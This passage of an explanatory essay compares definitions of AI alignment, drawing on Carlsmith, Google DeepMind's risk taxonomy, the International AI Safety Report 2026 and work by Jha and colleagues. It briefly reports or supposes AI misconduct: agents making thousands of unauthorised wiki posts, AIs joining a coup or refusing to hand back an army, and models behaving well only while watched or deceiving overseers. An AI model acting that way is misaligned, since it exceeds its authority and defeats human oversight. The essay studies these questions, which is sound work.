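- They *handle* it if they build such agents and stay in control, but can't safely use the agents' main abilities. They might, for example, let the agents do only mathematics.
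- They *solve* it if they build such agents, stay in control, gain the main benefits and can safely get the agents to use their main abilities.

A treaty that stops anyone from building superintelligence would avoid the problem. Carlsmith calls safety without the benefits a "costly non-failure" and thinks people should accept it if they have to.

Carlsmith mainly wants people to have safe, superintelligent help with whatever comes next. Solving the problem in this sense doesn't require an AI that shares human values completely. He thinks people demand such an AI because they picture a superintelligence that nobody can restrain or correct, so that any error in its values would ruin the future. He doesn't take that picture for granted, because limits on an AI's options, rules such as "don't lie" and a willingness to accept correction might all help. The solution also doesn't have to work forever,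 work for the most powerful AI physically possible, or prevent an imminent disaster caused by somebody else's AI.

This settles several hard cases. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI tries to, it hasn't gone rogue, because its makers intended this. A dictator's AI general hasn't gone rogue if it invades a neighbouring country on his orders, but it has if it refuses to give the army back when he asks. If people hand power to AIs without being manipulated or forced, they haven't lost control in Carlsmith's sense, although the result may still be bad. An AI that melts the world's chips because its makers told it to isn't rogue. A totalitarian government that uses superintelligent AI for repression, when it could use it to cure cancer, may still have solved the alignment problem.

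Some cases depend on what a designer intended. Suppose a company's written principles imply that its AI should lie about its abilities to a suspected terrorist, and the company never thought about this. Carlsmith accepts that there may be no clear answer to whether the company intended the lie. But if the principles somehow implied that the AI should kill everyone, he would call this unintended, because the company would certainly have said no.

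Carlsmith's definition works less well when the user and the designer want different things. For example, an army's AIs might join a coup because they are secretly loyal to their developer. The army would clearly have lost control of its AIs, but they wouldn't have gone rogue by this definition, because their designer intended what they did. The definition also leaves open whether people ought to have control over AIs. Carlsmith thinks AIs may matter morally, and fears that his work could help people treat them unjustly.

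### How official schemes divide the risks

Companies and governments mostly classify risks, and use "alignment" to name one part of the work. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's approach in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. (Rohin Shah defended Christiano's definition in 2018.) The paper divides risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent, because a malicious person and a malicious AI require different precautions.

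In this scheme, misuse means that a user tells an AI to do harm against the developer's wishes. Misalignment means that the AI knowingly does harm against the developer's wishes. A mistake is harm that the AI didn't foresee, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

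Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" broadly, to include an AI that has learned an instinctive bias and one that sincerely believes its developer is wrong and some harmful act is good. Mythos 5 would therefore probably count as misaligned during the security tests, even if it never consciously admitted that its targets were real. MCAS fits best under mistakes.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the categories can overlap and don't cover everything. Neither misuse nor misalignment describes a coup in which the head of an AI company uses the company's own obedient AI to seize power, because both involve harm that the developer doesn't want.

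The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, backed by more than 30 nations and international organisations, does cover that case. According to ASIS International, it defines misuse as intentionally using AI to cause harm or for criminal purposes, and doesn't mention the developer's wishes. Its other two categories are malfunctions and systemic risks. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy under systemic risks.

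Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* shows that the category of malfunctions includes both loss of control and ordinary unreliability, such as faulty code and misleading medical advice. The category therefore groups a hostile AI with an incompetent one, whereas Google DeepMind separates them. A single category may be enough for a minister who wants to know whether anybody meant harm. An engineer has to know which kind of malfunction it was, because better testing will catch many unintentional errors but may not catch an AI that behaves well only while people are watching.

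*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* explains why many researchers avoid the question of motive. A common definition of alignment mentions an AI's goals, values and behaviour, but scientists don't know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. In practice, most of them study whether AI "behaves as intended".

### What depends on the word

How an organisation defines its subject affects what it works on. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their research plan because they expect ordinary safety engineering to handle most of them. They leave out structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a single developer can't easily provide. Both reasons are sensible for a developer, but someone else then has to fund work on problems such as gradual disempowerment. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*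 (2026), Großmann fears that waiting for a solution to alignment will delay spending on making institutions more resilient.

Either definition can cause problems for funders. A diplomat and a chip designer could both apply for a grant in "alignment research" under the broad definition, but neither could under the narrow one, even if the diplomat would do more to prevent a catastrophe. A funder can avoid this by naming the work it will pay for.

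The definition also affects how alignment work is evaluated. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three aims that people call alignment: that an AI reliably does its task, that it doesn't worsen harmful trends in society, and that it doesn't take over. These aims can conflict. Teaching a model to invent fewer facts makes it more reliable and may reduce misinformation, but people who fear a takeover may object, because a model that understands its situation better could also be better at deceiving its overseers.

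The European Union's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent without separating these aims. Jha and colleagues warn that an auditor could therefore test whether a model can copy itself when the worry is racial bias, or the reverse. They also want conferences to use different reviewers for different kinds of research.

They go further and argue that no single ideal of alignment can include all three aims, since progress on one may set back another. That doesn't follow, because a drug can help the heart and harm the kidneys, and "health" still covers both. But a doctor who reported only that a patient's health had improved would leave out what the patient most needs to know, and so would an alignment score that combined all three aims.

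Großmann adds that evaluators have to specify the target in advance, because otherwise they can call almost any harm "unintended" afterwards and blame it on misalignment.

The choice also affects what companies tell the public. In early September 2026 researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on an abandoned German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not disclosed this and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. The framework appeared on 16 September. According to Großmann, it counts unauthorised, deceptive or otherwise unintended behaviour as misalignment even if it causes no harm. A definition based on harm would have given OpenAI an excuse not to disclose the posts, because the wiki was barely used and had received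 only about 20 edits in the previous decade.

Loose use of "aligned" does the most damage in claims of success. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger points out that when researchers call a model "very aligned", they often mean only that it seems so to them. Showing that it is aligned is a separate problem, which he calls assurance and thinks may be much harder. He also objects to calling a model simply aligned or not, since no model is perfectly aligned and nobody knows how much alignment is enough. He notes that all these confusions make the situation look safer than it is.

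The question of "enough" is more pressing when a model is widely used. To take invented numbers, even a model that does something seriously wrong in one conversation out of a million would do so 1,000 times a day if people had a billion conversations with it daily.

A model that passes every test on its own may also behave differently in a group. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers built organisations out of several AI agents trained to follow Claude's constitution. The organisations were better than single agents at achieving business goals but worse at following the constitution's ethical principles.

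Großmann's conclusion that alignment can't be solved depends on a demanding definition of a solution. The mathematical results he relies on show that no general method can certify every possible AI in every possible situation. They don't show that people can't build a particular AI and use it safely, which is all Carlsmith asks for. The difference matters for MIRI's call to halt AI development until people have solved the alignment problem. Under Großmann's standard, the halt would be permanent because nobody could ever meet it. Under Carlsmith's, the halt could end while a second, less careful developer was still about to lose control of its own AI.
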